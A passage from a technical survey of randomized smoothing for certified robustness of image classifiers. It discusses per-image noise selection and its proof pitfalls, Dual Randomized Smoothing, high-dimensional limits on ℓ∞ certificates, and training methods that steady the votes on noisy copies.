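The three rows of the ImageNet table come from three separately trained networks. At σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of a 224×224 image typically lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 97 from the original (0.25 times the square root of 150,528). Training only on clean photographs does not expose a network to images like this, so Cohen and colleagues train each network on noisy images, as PixelDP did, with the same σ used for certification.

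This can be justified by looking at what training should maximise, which is the probability that the network votes for the correct class $c$ on a noisy copy. A vote is all or nothing and cannot guide gradual training, so replace it with the network's score for the correct class, $s_c$, a number between 0 and 1. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\left[s_c(x+\varepsilon)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ln s_c(x+\varepsilon)\right].$$

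The left side approximates the logarithm of the correct class's vote share. The right side is the negative of the ordinary classification loss on noisy images. Lowering this loss therefore raises a lower bound on roughly the quantity that sets the radius. Both expectations are over noise with the same σ, so training with a different σ improves the vote share for that σ instead.

Cohen and colleagues kept the certification noise at σ = 0.5 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy was best when the two matched, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

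### What a best-σ table describes

Papers often report the highest certified accuracy that any σ achieves at each radius. For the classifiers above, that gives the first row here:

| | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best σ for each radius | 67 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| σ = 0.25 only | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 only | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
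| σ = 1.00 only | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The first row is the upper edge of three curves, which Alfarra and colleagues call the envelope, and no single classifier achieves it. Someone deploying a classifier has to pick one σ before knowing how large the attacks will be. A σ of 0.25 gives no provable protection at a radius of 1.0, and a σ of 1.0 loses 11 points at a radius of 0.5.

The envelope is still useful for showing what is achievable at one radius chosen in advance. It is misleading if someone reads the row as describing a single system with 67% ordinary accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at radius 3.0. It also favours methods with more settings to try, because each extra setting is another chance for a high score on the same test images.

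Running all three classifiers on every image and keeping the answer with the largest radius is not a valid way to get the whole row at once. It is the same as choosing σ separately for each image, which the proof does not cover.

### Why choosing σ freely breaks the proof

The radius formula compares the noisy copies of $x$ with the noisy copies of an attacked image $x'$, assuming the same σ for both. If the classifier chooses σ separately for each image, it may use a different σ on $x'$, and the certificate then no longer guarantees its prediction there.

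In a small example of the failure, the input is a single number, and the base classifier returns B between 0.1 and 1.1 and A everywhere else. The system uses σ = 0.1 or σ = 1.0, whichever gives the larger radius. We assume it has the exact vote shares.

| Input | With σ = 0.1 | With σ = 1.0 | Answer given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A, radius 0.10 | A, radius 0.455 | A |
| 0.44 | B, radius 0.34 | A, radius 0.31 | B |

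At input 0, the system picks σ = 1.0 and certifies the answer A up to a distance of 0.455. An attacker moves the input by 0.44, inside the certified radius. The system now picks σ = 0.1 and answers B. The formula still holds for a fixed σ, because a classifier that used σ = 1.0 at both points would have answered A both times.

### Data-dependent smoothing

Alfarra and colleagues choose σ by gradient ascent. Starting from the σ used in training, they estimate the radius from noisy copies of the image, calculate how it changes with σ, and adjust σ slightly to increase the radius. To make this estimate less erratic, they draw standard noise and multiply it by σ, so that changing σ rescales the noise without redrawing it. After a set number of steps, they run the usual certification with 100,000 fresh samples at the chosen σ. The best σ was 0.368 for one image when the fixed setting was 0.5,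 and 0.423 for another when the fixed setting was 0.25.

The first version of their method certified these radii as if σ were fixed. Súkeník and colleagues call such results "not trustworthy" and criticise other papers that optimised σ for each test image in the same way. A later version of the paper acknowledges the problem and fixes it by storing every image the system has processed, along with the answer and the certified region. If a new image falls inside a stored region but gets a different answer, the system replaces that answer with the stored one and shrinks the new region to fit inside the old. If the new image is outside the stored region but the two regions overlap, the system shrinks the new region until the overlap is gone.

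This removes contradictions, but the certificate now depends on the order in which images arrive. In the example above, if the system receives 0 first, it stores A with a radius of 0.455 and later changes its answer at 0.44 to A. If it receives 0.44 first, it stores B with a radius of 0.34, and when 0 arrives, it still answers A but cuts the radius to 0.10. In an actual attack, the system may receive only the altered image and never the original, so no stored region protects it.

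In their experiments, Alfarra and colleagues never found two overlapping regions with different answers, so the memory never changed a radius. This is weak evidence that the answers would stay consistent under attack, because regions around unrelated test photographs would almost never meet, whatever σ the system chose. Two 224×224 photographs whose colour values typically differ by 0.2 are about 78 apart, while the certified radii were at most about 4. Testing the choice of σ would require attacked copies of the photographs that lie inside the regions.

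With those reservations, the reported accuracies on ImageNet were as follows, in per cent. All three columns are envelopes.

| Radius | Fixed σ | σ chosen per image | Per image, in training too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 66.6 | 67.8 | 67.4 |
| 0.5 | 49.0 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| 1.0 | 37.4 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| 2.0 | 19.4 | 23.4 | 25.0 |
| 3.0 | 12.0 | 14.6 | 17.2 |

The middle column uses the same networks as the first, so its gains of roughly 3 to 5 points at positive radii come from the choice of σ. It also had one more setting to optimise, since the envelope takes the best number of ascent steps as well as the best starting σ. The networks in the last column had 30 extra passes over the training images, which may explain some of the improvement. The abstract reports a 6% gain over the strongest baseline at a radius of 0.5, but the results in the body of the paper show a gain of 4.2 points,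 from 54.6% to 58.8%, with networks that had also trained on adversarial examples.

### How far σ can vary in high dimensions

Another possible repair is to let σ change gradually from one image to the next and account for the change in the proof. Súkeník and colleagues worked out the worst case for two images with different noise levels and found that it allows almost no variation in σ.

The worst base classifier has a flat boundary when the two noise levels are equal and a spherical one when they differ, because the length of the noise is then the best indicator of which level was used. In $N$ dimensions, Gaussian noise has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt N$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ. For a 224×224 colour image, the length is about 388σ. If σ falls by 1%, the typical length falls by 3.9σ, more than five standard deviations. A base classifier could therefore distinguish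 the two levels almost every time and give a different answer for each. The vote shares on the original image do not rule out such a classifier, so the proof has to allow for it.

The resulting limit has a simple approximate form. If the original image uses $\sigma_0$ and the attacked one uses a smaller $\sigma_1$, no certificate is possible when

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}<\sqrt{1-2\sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-p_A)}{N}}}.$$

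The exact version gives these minimum ratios, with ImageNet images at 256×256 pixels:

| $p_A$ | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

An ImageNet image with $p_A=0.99$ and σ = 0.5 cannot be certified against any image whose σ is below about 0.4975. Switching between 0.25 and 0.5 is far too large a change. This limit applies when the two images are almost identical, and their noise levels have to be even closer when the images are a useful distance apart.

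Súkeník and colleagues then built a method that respects the limit. They require σ to satisfy

$$\left|\ln\sigma(x)-\ln\sigma(x')\right|\le r\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for a small constant $r$, and certify a radius only if the proof holds for the most extreme σ that this condition permits at each distance. Their σ depends on how far the image is from its 20 nearest training images. Isolated images get more noise, on the theory that they are further from a decision boundary. With $r=0.01$, two images ten units apart may differ in σ by at most about 10.5%.

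On CIFAR-10, this method made the drop at the ceiling less abrupt when the base noise was 0.12 or 0.25. It generally did worse than a fixed σ when the base noise was 0.5, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed at any level. The method could not run on ImageNet because the certificate requires probabilities from a noncentral chi-squared distribution. With that many dimensions, the inputs to the formula are so large that the calculation becomes numerically unstable.

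The limit applies only where σ differs between the original image and the attacked one. If the system uses the same σ throughout a region around the image, the ratio is 1 and the ordinary proof works. A system could use very different σ values for photographs that are far apart, as long as a small perturbation provably won't change its choice of σ.

### Adaptive smoothing

The two-step adaptive smoothing of Lyu and colleagues avoids the problem in another way. Its first step is differentially private, which limits how much an attacker can shift that step's outcome. The proof adds this effect to the attacker's effect on the second step, so it holds even if the attack changes the choice made in the first.

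However, the first step chooses parts of the image, and a given vote share can certify the same radius for every image. The gain of up to 1.6 percentage points on ImageNet was also for ℓ∞ attacks, so it doesn't show that choosing σ per image would raise certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius.

### Dual Randomized Smoothing

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025; ICLR 2026) presents a two-stage system that uses smoothing to certify the choice of σ as well as the answer.

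1. A small network, called the variance estimator, looks at many noisy copies of the image and votes for one of a few permitted values of σ. The noise in this stage has the same level for every image. The usual certificate gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which the chosen value stays the same.
2. A second classifier labels fresh noisy copies made with the chosen σ. This gives the answer and a second radius, $R_c$, which assumes that σ is fixed.

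An image's certified radius is the smaller of two radii, one for the estimator's choice of σ and one for the label. If the estimator's choice is certified to 0.8 and the label to 1.2, the image's certified radius is 0.8. Within that distance, the system is guaranteed to use the same σ, so the label's certificate applies. Beyond it, the estimator might choose a different σ, and the proof doesn't cover that case. The system stores nothing between images, so their order makes no difference.

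Both stages rely on sampling, so both can fail. Sun and colleagues allow each a failure probability of 0.05%, which keeps the total at or below the customary 0.1%. Splitting the failure probability reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877 with σ = 1.0, 100,000 samples and 99% of the votes for the winning class. The noise in the first stage has to be at least as large as the largest σ available, or the maximum radius that stage can certify from its samples could limit the final radius.

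Sun and colleagues say they avoid the limit found by Súkeník and colleagues by using a Lipschitz argument instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The change of proof seems less important than they suggest. The limit disappears because σ is certified to be constant in the region, and either argument then gives the same radius. They also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. This is reassuring given the earlier errors with per-image noise.

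To train the estimator, they certify every training image at each permitted σ and treat the σ with the largest radius as the best choice. They use only 100 noisy copies for this to save time. A wrong choice matters little if the other σ gives nearly the same radius, so each σ's weight in the training labels depends on its radius. An extra penalty makes the estimator's votes on differently noised copies more consistent, which enlarges $R_\sigma$. For ImageNet, preparing these labels took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards, and training the estimator took another 63 hours on eight.

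Their ImageNet system chooses between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. They compare it with fixed noise and with Multiscale, an earlier method by Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin that always uses the largest σ that can certify the image. All the systems use a much stronger base classifier than the 2019 ResNet-50, and the certificates use 10,000 samples.

| System | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
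| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual, classifier unchanged | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, classifier fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The abstract reports ImageNet gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These gains are relative, although the abstract uses the word "relative" only for CIFAR-10. In percentage points, they are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8. At a radius of 2.0, Multiscale is 8.2 points ahead.

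The dual system is a compromise that gives reasonable results across the whole range with a single classifier. The fixed σ = 0.5 classifier has higher certified accuracy at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, even without fine-tuning, and the fixed σ = 1.0 classifier does at 2.0. Someone who needs protection only up to 1.5 would do better with σ = 0.5 and no estimator. Someone who also wants guarantees at 2.0 can use the dual system, whose certified accuracy is 3.8, 4.4 and 1.2 points lower than that of σ = 0.5 at the three smaller radii and 17 points higher at 2.0.

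With the unchanged classifier, the extra stage lowers the share of images certified at a radius of 1.5 to 28.0%, below the share for either fixed noise level. The share would have been at least 34.8% if the estimator had always picked the better σ and its own certificate, $R_\sigma$, had never been smaller than $R_c$, so the lost images come from failures of these two conditions. Fine-tuning the classifier on the chosen noise levels recovers much of the loss.

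Offering more values of σ increases these losses. On CIFAR-10, with the classifier unchanged, Sun and colleagues certified 48.4% of the images at a radius of 0.5 when the estimator chose between 0.25 and 0.5. Adding 1.0 to the options lowered this to 41.3%, and also adding 0.75 lowered it to 35.0%. A fixed σ = 0.25 gave 57.0%. The larger sets allow guarantees at radii too large for σ = 0.5, but each added option is another value the estimator can wrongly choose and creates another boundary near which it cannot certify its choice.

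The second stage can also use a different network for each σ, because the proof requires only that the choice stays constant near the image. A system could therefore combine networks trained at different noise levels, such as the three from 2019. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues paired a network specialised for σ = 0.25 with another for σ = 1.0. Replacing both with stronger versions improved the combined system without any change to the method. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds with the dual method and 14.1 seconds with ordinary smoothing.

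## What high resolution does to certified radii (2019 to 2022)

The radius formula contains σ and the vote shares, but not the number of pixels. With σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes, the certified radius is 1.16 for both a 56×56 thumbnail and a 224×224 photograph. But the photograph has 16 times as many values, so a perturbation of that length spread evenly over it changes each value by only a quarter as much as it would in the thumbnail. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the worry that the same radius is "less impressive" on the larger image. They reply that larger images tolerate more noise, so the classifier can use a larger σ.

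### Averaging away the noise

Cohen and colleagues show a photograph of a hummingbird at both sizes with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise at 224×224 pixels but not at 56×56. Neighbouring pixels in a large photograph mostly repeat each other, so averaging a block of them keeps the picture and cancels much of the noise. If each value in a $k\times k$ block has independent noise with standard deviation $k\sigma$, the noise in the block's average has standard deviation

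$$\frac{\sqrt{k^2}\;k\sigma}{k^2}=\sigma.$$

Their proof covers the case $k=2$. It converts any smoothed classifier for small images into one for images twice as wide and twice as high. The new classifier adds noise of 2σ instead of σ, averages every 2×2 block and passes the result to the old base classifier. The base classifier receives noisy images with the same distribution as before, so the votes stay the same, and the radius doubles because the noise level has doubled. Applying the construction twice goes from 56×56 to 224×224 and quadruples both the noise and the radius. A network trained on the full-size images might do better, since averaging discards fine detail.

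But the larger radius doesn't mean more protection. Suppose the perturbation grows with the image, so that each changed value becomes a $k\times k$ block of identical changes. Its length is then

$$\sqrt{k^2\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}=k\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

A radius of 0.5 at 56×56 and a radius of 2.0 at 224×224 cover the same visible change. A perturbation of either length, spread evenly, changes each input value by about 1.3 brightness steps. The two guarantees are equivalent in Cohen and colleagues' construction, because averaging each 4×4 block of pixels divides the length of any perturbation by at least 4. An attack shorter than 2.0 on the large image therefore becomes one shorter than 0.5 on the small image. Dividing each radius by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values, makes guarantees comparable across resolutions.

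In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested the argument on CIFAR-10 at three image sizes. They shrank the images, added the noise, and then enlarged the noisy images back to 32×32 by repeating pixels, so that every classifier had the same number of parameters. The largest σ at which they could certify the median image was 0.12 at 8×8 pixels, 0.25 at 16×16 and 0.5 at 32×32. This fits the prediction that the tolerable noise doubles when the image's width doubles, although the match is rough because they tried only four noise levels, each about twice the last.

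ImageNet images are seven times as wide as CIFAR-10 images, so the same rule would let them tolerate seven times the noise. Cohen and colleagues' ordinary accuracies, in per cent, show nothing of the kind:

| σ | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 77 | 67 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 57 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 44 |

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are too different as tasks for the rule to apply. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes, and telling some of them apart takes detail that block averaging would remove. Kumar and colleagues point out that people usually collect high-resolution datasets for tasks that can't be done at low resolution. They compared the median certified radius on the two datasets at σ = 0.25 and found no substantial increase on ImageNet. So higher resolution lets a classifier tolerate more noise when the task stays the same, but the greater difficulty of ImageNet offsets most of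 that benefit.

### What an ℓ2 radius is worth in ℓ∞

Resolution matters much more for ℓ∞ attacks. An attack that changes all $d$ values by $\epsilon$ has ℓ2 length $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so an ℓ2 radius of $R$ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $R/\sqrt d$. The table shows this calculation for the two datasets, using a change of 8 brightness steps, a common size in tests of ℓ∞ defences.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (224×224) |
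| --- | --- | --- |
| Input values, $d$ | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| $\sqrt d$ | 55.4 | 388 |
| ℓ2 length of a change of 8/255 to every value | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| ℓ∞ radius guaranteed by an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| Smallest σ that can certify 8/255 | 0.46 | 3.2 |

The last row uses the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ for 100,000 samples, which assumes that the network classifies every noisy copy correctly. If it classified 99% of them correctly, ImageNet would need a σ of about 5.3. Even a σ of 3.2 is more than three times the full range from black to white. By the averaging argument, a 224×224 photograph with σ = 3.2 is at least as easy to classify as a 32×32 thumbnail with σ = 0.46. CIFAR-10 networks classify such thumbnails correctly about two times in three, with only ten classes to choose from. An ImageNet network would have to pick the right class out of 1,000 for almost every noisy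 copy of the photograph.

The conversion is useful for the smallest ℓ∞ attack that an image file can record, which changes each value by at most one step. Certifying against it requires an ℓ2 radius of 388/255, or 1.52. Cohen and colleagues' σ = 0.5 classifier had 29% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5, so its certified accuracy against this attack is probably only a little lower. Gowal and colleagues' interval method, which avoids the $\sqrt d$ penalty, had reached 6.13% certified accuracy at the same attack size on 64×64 images. For very small attacks, smoothing was therefore ahead on ImageNet even in ℓ∞, a norm that suits it badly, provided a small chance of a false certificate was acceptable.

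### Other kinds of noise

For Gaussian noise, the conversion loses nothing, even though it certifies a whole ball to cover the cube of ℓ∞ attacks inside it. The worst base classifier has a flat boundary, and if that boundary faces a corner of the cube, changing every value by $\epsilon$ moves the input straight toward it. The remaining hope was a different noise distribution. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other distributions would give natural guarantees in other norms, and in 2020 Greg Yang and colleagues were among those who extended smoothing to many such distributions.

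The limits that researchers proved that year cover the whole family of ℓp norms,

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Bigl(\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Bigr)^{1/p},$$

which includes ℓ2 and approaches ℓ∞ as $p$ grows. For $p\ge2$, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓp radius equal to the ℓ2 radius divided by $d^{1/2-1/p}$. That divisor is 1 for ℓ2 and $\sqrt d$ for ℓ∞. For ℓ4 it is $d^{1/4}$, or about 20 on ImageNet.

Kumar and colleagues assume that every value gets independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. Their proof uses a very simple base classifier, which adds up all the values in the noisy image and compares the total with fixed thresholds. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt d$. An attacker who raises every value by $\epsilon$ raises the total by $\epsilon d$, with no cancellation.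 The attack therefore overtakes the noise once $\epsilon$ reaches some multiple of $\sigma/\sqrt d$, whatever the shape of the distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean, gives the multiple. For $p_A\ge\frac12$, the largest radius that anyone can certify from the vote shares satisfies

$$R_p\le\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt2\;d^{\frac12-\frac1p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

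With σ = 0.5, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the ℓ∞ radii are:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified with Gaussian noise | 5.4/255 | 0.76/255 |
| Upper limit for any noise of this kind | 16.3/255 | 2.3/255 |

The upper limit allows a threefold improvement over Gaussian noise, but the values in both rows are seven times smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Kumar and colleagues prove a second bound for generalised Gaussian noise, a family that includes Laplace and Gaussian noise and has uniform noise as a limiting case. This bound is tighter when the votes are nearly unanimous.

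Noise drawn uniformly from a cube around the image gives very small certified ℓ∞ radii on ImageNet, even though an ℓ∞ ball is itself a cube. If a cube of width $2b$ is shifted by $\epsilon$ in every coordinate, the fraction of it that still overlaps the original is $(1-\epsilon/2b)^d$. With 150,528 coordinates, even a tiny shift moves most of the cube outside the original, where a base classifier can tell which cube a noisy copy came from. The ℓ∞ radius is always below $2b/d$, which at σ = 0.5 is about 0.003 brightness steps, even with perfect votes.

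These bounds depend on the vote shares, so another noise distribution might still give larger certified radii if networks could classify images more accurately under it. Kumar and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by retraining the network for each noise distribution. The correct class's vote share depended on the standard deviation of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption of independence and allow any noise distribution. They require only that the guarantee hold for every base classifier whenever the winner leads the runner-up by more than $g$.

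1. If the guarantee holds for every base classifier, then shifting the noise by an allowed attack can change the probability of any event by at most $g$. Otherwise some base classifier could exploit the difference.
2. In one dimension, this forces the noise to spread out. No interval as long as the attack can contain more than a share $g$ of the probability.
3. In $d$ dimensions, at least $d/2$ of the attacks that push values to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ are at right angles to one another. Each has a small ℓ∞ norm and a large ℓ2 norm, so the noise has to spread widely in every one of these directions, and by Pythagoras' theorem the spreads add up.
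4. Removing the noisiest pixel and repeating the argument on the rest shows that the noise cannot hide in a few pixels.

For $p>2$, at least 99% of the values need noise whose variance grows in proportion to $d^{1-2/p}$. For ℓ∞ the variance grows in proportion to $d$, so ImageNet needs 49 times the variance of CIFAR-10, or seven times the standard deviation. Blum and colleagues conclude that, for ℓ∞, smoothing can do little better than certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by $\sqrt d$.

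"Almost" allows a wide margin here, and they did not try to optimise the constants in their proof. For an attack of 8/255 on ImageNet and a gap of 0.5, their inequality requires a typical noise level of about 0.6 per value, while Gaussian noise would need a σ of 18. The theorem shows that the required noise grows with $d$ whatever noise is used, but taken literally it does not rule out a useful certificate at that attack size from some cleverly correlated noise.

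Their own experiment shows how much easier it is to certify small images. On CIFAR-10, they combined Gaussian noise with a form of adversarial training and reported the best certified accuracy at an attack size of 2/255 among methods that used no extra training data or pre-trained models. That attack size corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 on CIFAR-10 but 3.04 on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues' noisiest classifier certified 12% of the images at a radius of 3.0.

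*Towards Assessment of Randomized Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) approaches the question through differential privacy and covers ℓ2 attacks as well. The paper scores a noise distribution by the expected size of the largest noise value in the image. It derives the smallest score that any additive noise could have while keeping the Rényi divergence between the original and attacked images within a set limit. For both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, Gaussian noise exceeds this minimum by a factor that grows only like $\sqrt{\ln d}$. This factor grows because the largest of $d$ Gaussian values tends to increase with $d$, though its expected size is still at most 4.2σ for CIFAR-10 and 5.0σ for ImageNet. The exponential mechanism, another standard tool from privacy research, exceeds the ℓ∞ minimum by a factor that grows like $\sqrt d$. These results don't prove that Gaussian noise is the best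 choice, because the minimum is known only up to a constant, but they leave little reason to look for a distribution that scales better.

### Using more than the vote shares

All these limits allow for the worst base classifier that fits the votes. Kumar and colleagues note that extra information about the classifier could give a larger radius. In Cohen and colleagues' one-dimensional example, a 54% vote for "yes" at 0 certifies a radius of only 0.10. By symmetry, the vote share has zero slope there. This rules out the worst linear classifier with the same 54%, whose share would fall at a rate of 0.40 per unit. Among classifiers with a 54% share and zero slope at 0, the worst one returns "yes" only within 0.74 of the input. Its majority survives any shift up to 0.43, so using the slope as well as the vote share raises the provable radius to 0.43. Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues developed certificates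 that use slopes in this way.

Votes at a second noise level can serve the same purpose. Suppose there are two classes and the top one gets 90% of the votes at σ = 0.5. The worst case is a flat boundary 0.64 away, which would give the top class 74% of the votes at σ = 1.0. If its measured share at σ = 1.0 is 88%, the boundary cannot be flat, so the proof has fewer dangerous classifiers to cover. Double sampling, a 2022 method by Linyi Li and co-authors (not the group behind the Rényi bound), gets this extra information from a second noise distribution, while the smoothed classifier keeps its original one. Choosing σ separately for each image is a different approach, and high dimension leaves almost no room for σ to vary.

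Limits on input values can also help, because a certificate does not have to cover attacks that would push values out of range. Yiwen Kou and colleagues (2022) and Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein (2023) built certificates for inputs with bounded values. The bounds help most against attacks concentrated on a few values. A mid-grey value can move by at most 0.5, so an attack of length 2.0 on a mid-grey image has to change at least 16 values. The bounds help much less against an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, because any value between 8 and 247 on the 0 to 255 scale can still move the full distance in either direction. Blum and colleagues' proof uses exactly these moves.

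### Discarding some of the noisy copies

A system might also try to raise the winner's vote share by discarding noisy copies that look unusable and counting only the remaining votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the ordinary radius formula can fail for such a system, because the formula does not account for how the share of discarded copies can change when an attacker alters the image. One valid repair is to count each class's surviving votes as a share of all the copies, including the discarded ones. If the system discards nine copies out of ten and one class wins 90% of the remaining votes, that class's share is then only 9%.

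They applied a published filter that keeps only copies the network classifies with more than 90% confidence to CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25. Putting the vote shares among the remaining copies into the formula appeared to certify 60% of the images at a radius of 0.5. The valid calculation certified 32%, and ordinary smoothing without a filter certified 39%. In a separate search over 128 images, they confirmed 12 cases in which the label changed inside the radius given by the faulty calculation.

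With some filters, a sharper proof recovers part of the loss. Khilji and colleagues designed one filter so that its effect on the noise was provably limited. Using the sharper proof with this filter, they certified 892 of 2,000 CIFAR-style images at a radius of 0.2, compared with 725 by the repaired count and 948 with ordinary smoothing. They did not test ImageNet, and their image results give no reason to expect filtering to offset the effect of high dimension.

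One of their theorems does apply directly to photographs. If the system keeps only the noisy copies that fall in a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the ordinary formula remains valid for the votes on those copies. The set of valid images, with every value between 0 and 1, is convex, so a system could draw all its noisy copies from that set and keep the usual radius. For a mid-grey value and σ = 1.0, this restriction cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1.0 to 0.28, but a small change in the original then moves the average of the copies by only 8% of that change. The copies would look cleaner, but the signal shrinks more than the noise, so the base classifier's task becomes harder.

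## Base classifiers that recognise noisy images (2019 to 2026)

Cohen and colleagues' tight bound gives a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, so at a fixed σ the radius grows only if the base classifier recognises more of the noisy copies. At σ = 0.5, it must label 84% of them correctly for a radius of 0.5, 97.7% for 1.0 and 99.87% for 1.5. Most of the gains on ImageNet since 2019 have come from networks that get closer to labelling every noisy copy correctly.

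A simple model shows what such a network needs. Suppose that the correct class's lead over its strongest rival varies between noisy copies like a Gaussian variable with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The correct class gets a vote whenever the lead is positive, so $p_A=\Phi(m/s)$ and

$$R=\sigma\,\frac{m}{s}.$$

A larger radius therefore requires a larger average lead or smaller fluctuations. Halving the fluctuations doubles the radius if the average lead stays the same.

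### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy copies of ordinary photographs. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trained on noisy copies of attacked photographs instead. Their attack looks for the image $\hat x$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$ that most reduces the smoothed score of the correct class $y$:

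$$\hat x=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon}\;-\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\bigl[F_y(x'+\delta)\bigr].$$

Here $F_y$ is the network's score for class $y$ and $\delta$ is the Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues had suggested a similar attack that takes the logarithm before averaging, but found it ineffective.

The order matters because the logarithm gives heavy weight to scores near zero. Suppose we approximate the noise with two draws. One perturbation leaves the correct class with scores of 0.9 and 0.001, and another leaves it with 0.4 and 0.4. The average loss is 3.5 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so the older attack would choose the first. But the smoothed classifier depends on the average score, which is 0.45 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so the new attack correctly chooses the second.

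Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, so each training step works with a few noise draws:

1. Draw up to eight noise vectors for each training image.
2. Move the image a few steps in the direction that most increases the loss, keeping it within $\epsilon$ of the original. Average the scores over the same noise vectors at every step.
3. Add those noise vectors to the attacked image and train the network to give the correct label on the results.

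Taking the logarithm of a sample average makes the estimated direction slightly biased. Salman and colleagues also tried an unbiased estimate that needs no gradients from the network, but the attack was weak, probably because the estimate varied too much between sets of draws.

The robustness guarantee comes from running the unchanged CERTIFY procedure on the trained network, not from adversarial training itself. A flaw in the training therefore cannot make a certificate false, though it can lower the certified accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier without noise, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than the new method.

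With the same ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues used, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 127/255 (just under 0.5), from 19% to 28% at 2.0, and from 9% to 17% at 3.5. Later papers list 27% instead of 28% at 2.0.

Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 67% for Cohen and colleagues' classifier to 65% for the adversarially trained classifier behind the 56% result. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) collected these published figures in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. The adversarially trained classifier's votes on the photographs it recognised were closer to unanimous, so it could certify more of its correct answers. The share rose from 73% to 86% at a radius of 0.5, and from 43% to about two thirds at a radius of 2.0.

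### Steadier votes

Other methods try to reduce the fluctuations in the network's predictions directly. Consistency regularisation, which Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin proposed in 2020, adds a penalty when the predictions differ between two noisy copies of the same image, and needs no adversarial attacks during training. MACER (2020) adds a loss that rewards a larger certified radius. SmoothMix (2021) trains on blends of adversarial and noisy images.

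Ensembles reduce fluctuations by averaging the scores of several networks on each noisy copy. If the networks' fluctuations were independent, averaging $k$ networks would divide $s$ by $\sqrt k$ and multiply the radius by $\sqrt k$. The gain is much smaller because the networks all receive the same noisy image and tend to make the same mistakes. Miklós Horváth and colleagues built such ensembles in 2021 under the name Boosting, and DRT, also from 2021, trains ensembles too.

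These methods helped most at large radii. At a radius of 3.0, Cohen and colleagues' best certified accuracy was 12%. Adversarial training raised it to 20%, Boosting to 21.2% and DRT to 23.4%. At 0.5, certified accuracy did not rise above 57%, which both MACER and Boosting reached. DRT certified only 46.8% there, so training for unanimous votes at high noise seems to have reduced accuracy at small radii.

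### Removing the noise before classifying

By 2020, much better ImageNet classifiers than ResNet-50 existed, but they worked only on clean photographs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent example using a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. When the transformer was trained without noise, its smoothed version certified the correct class on only 0.4% of ImageNet images at σ = 0.5, even at radius 0.

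Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and a partly different team introduced in 2020, puts a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise:

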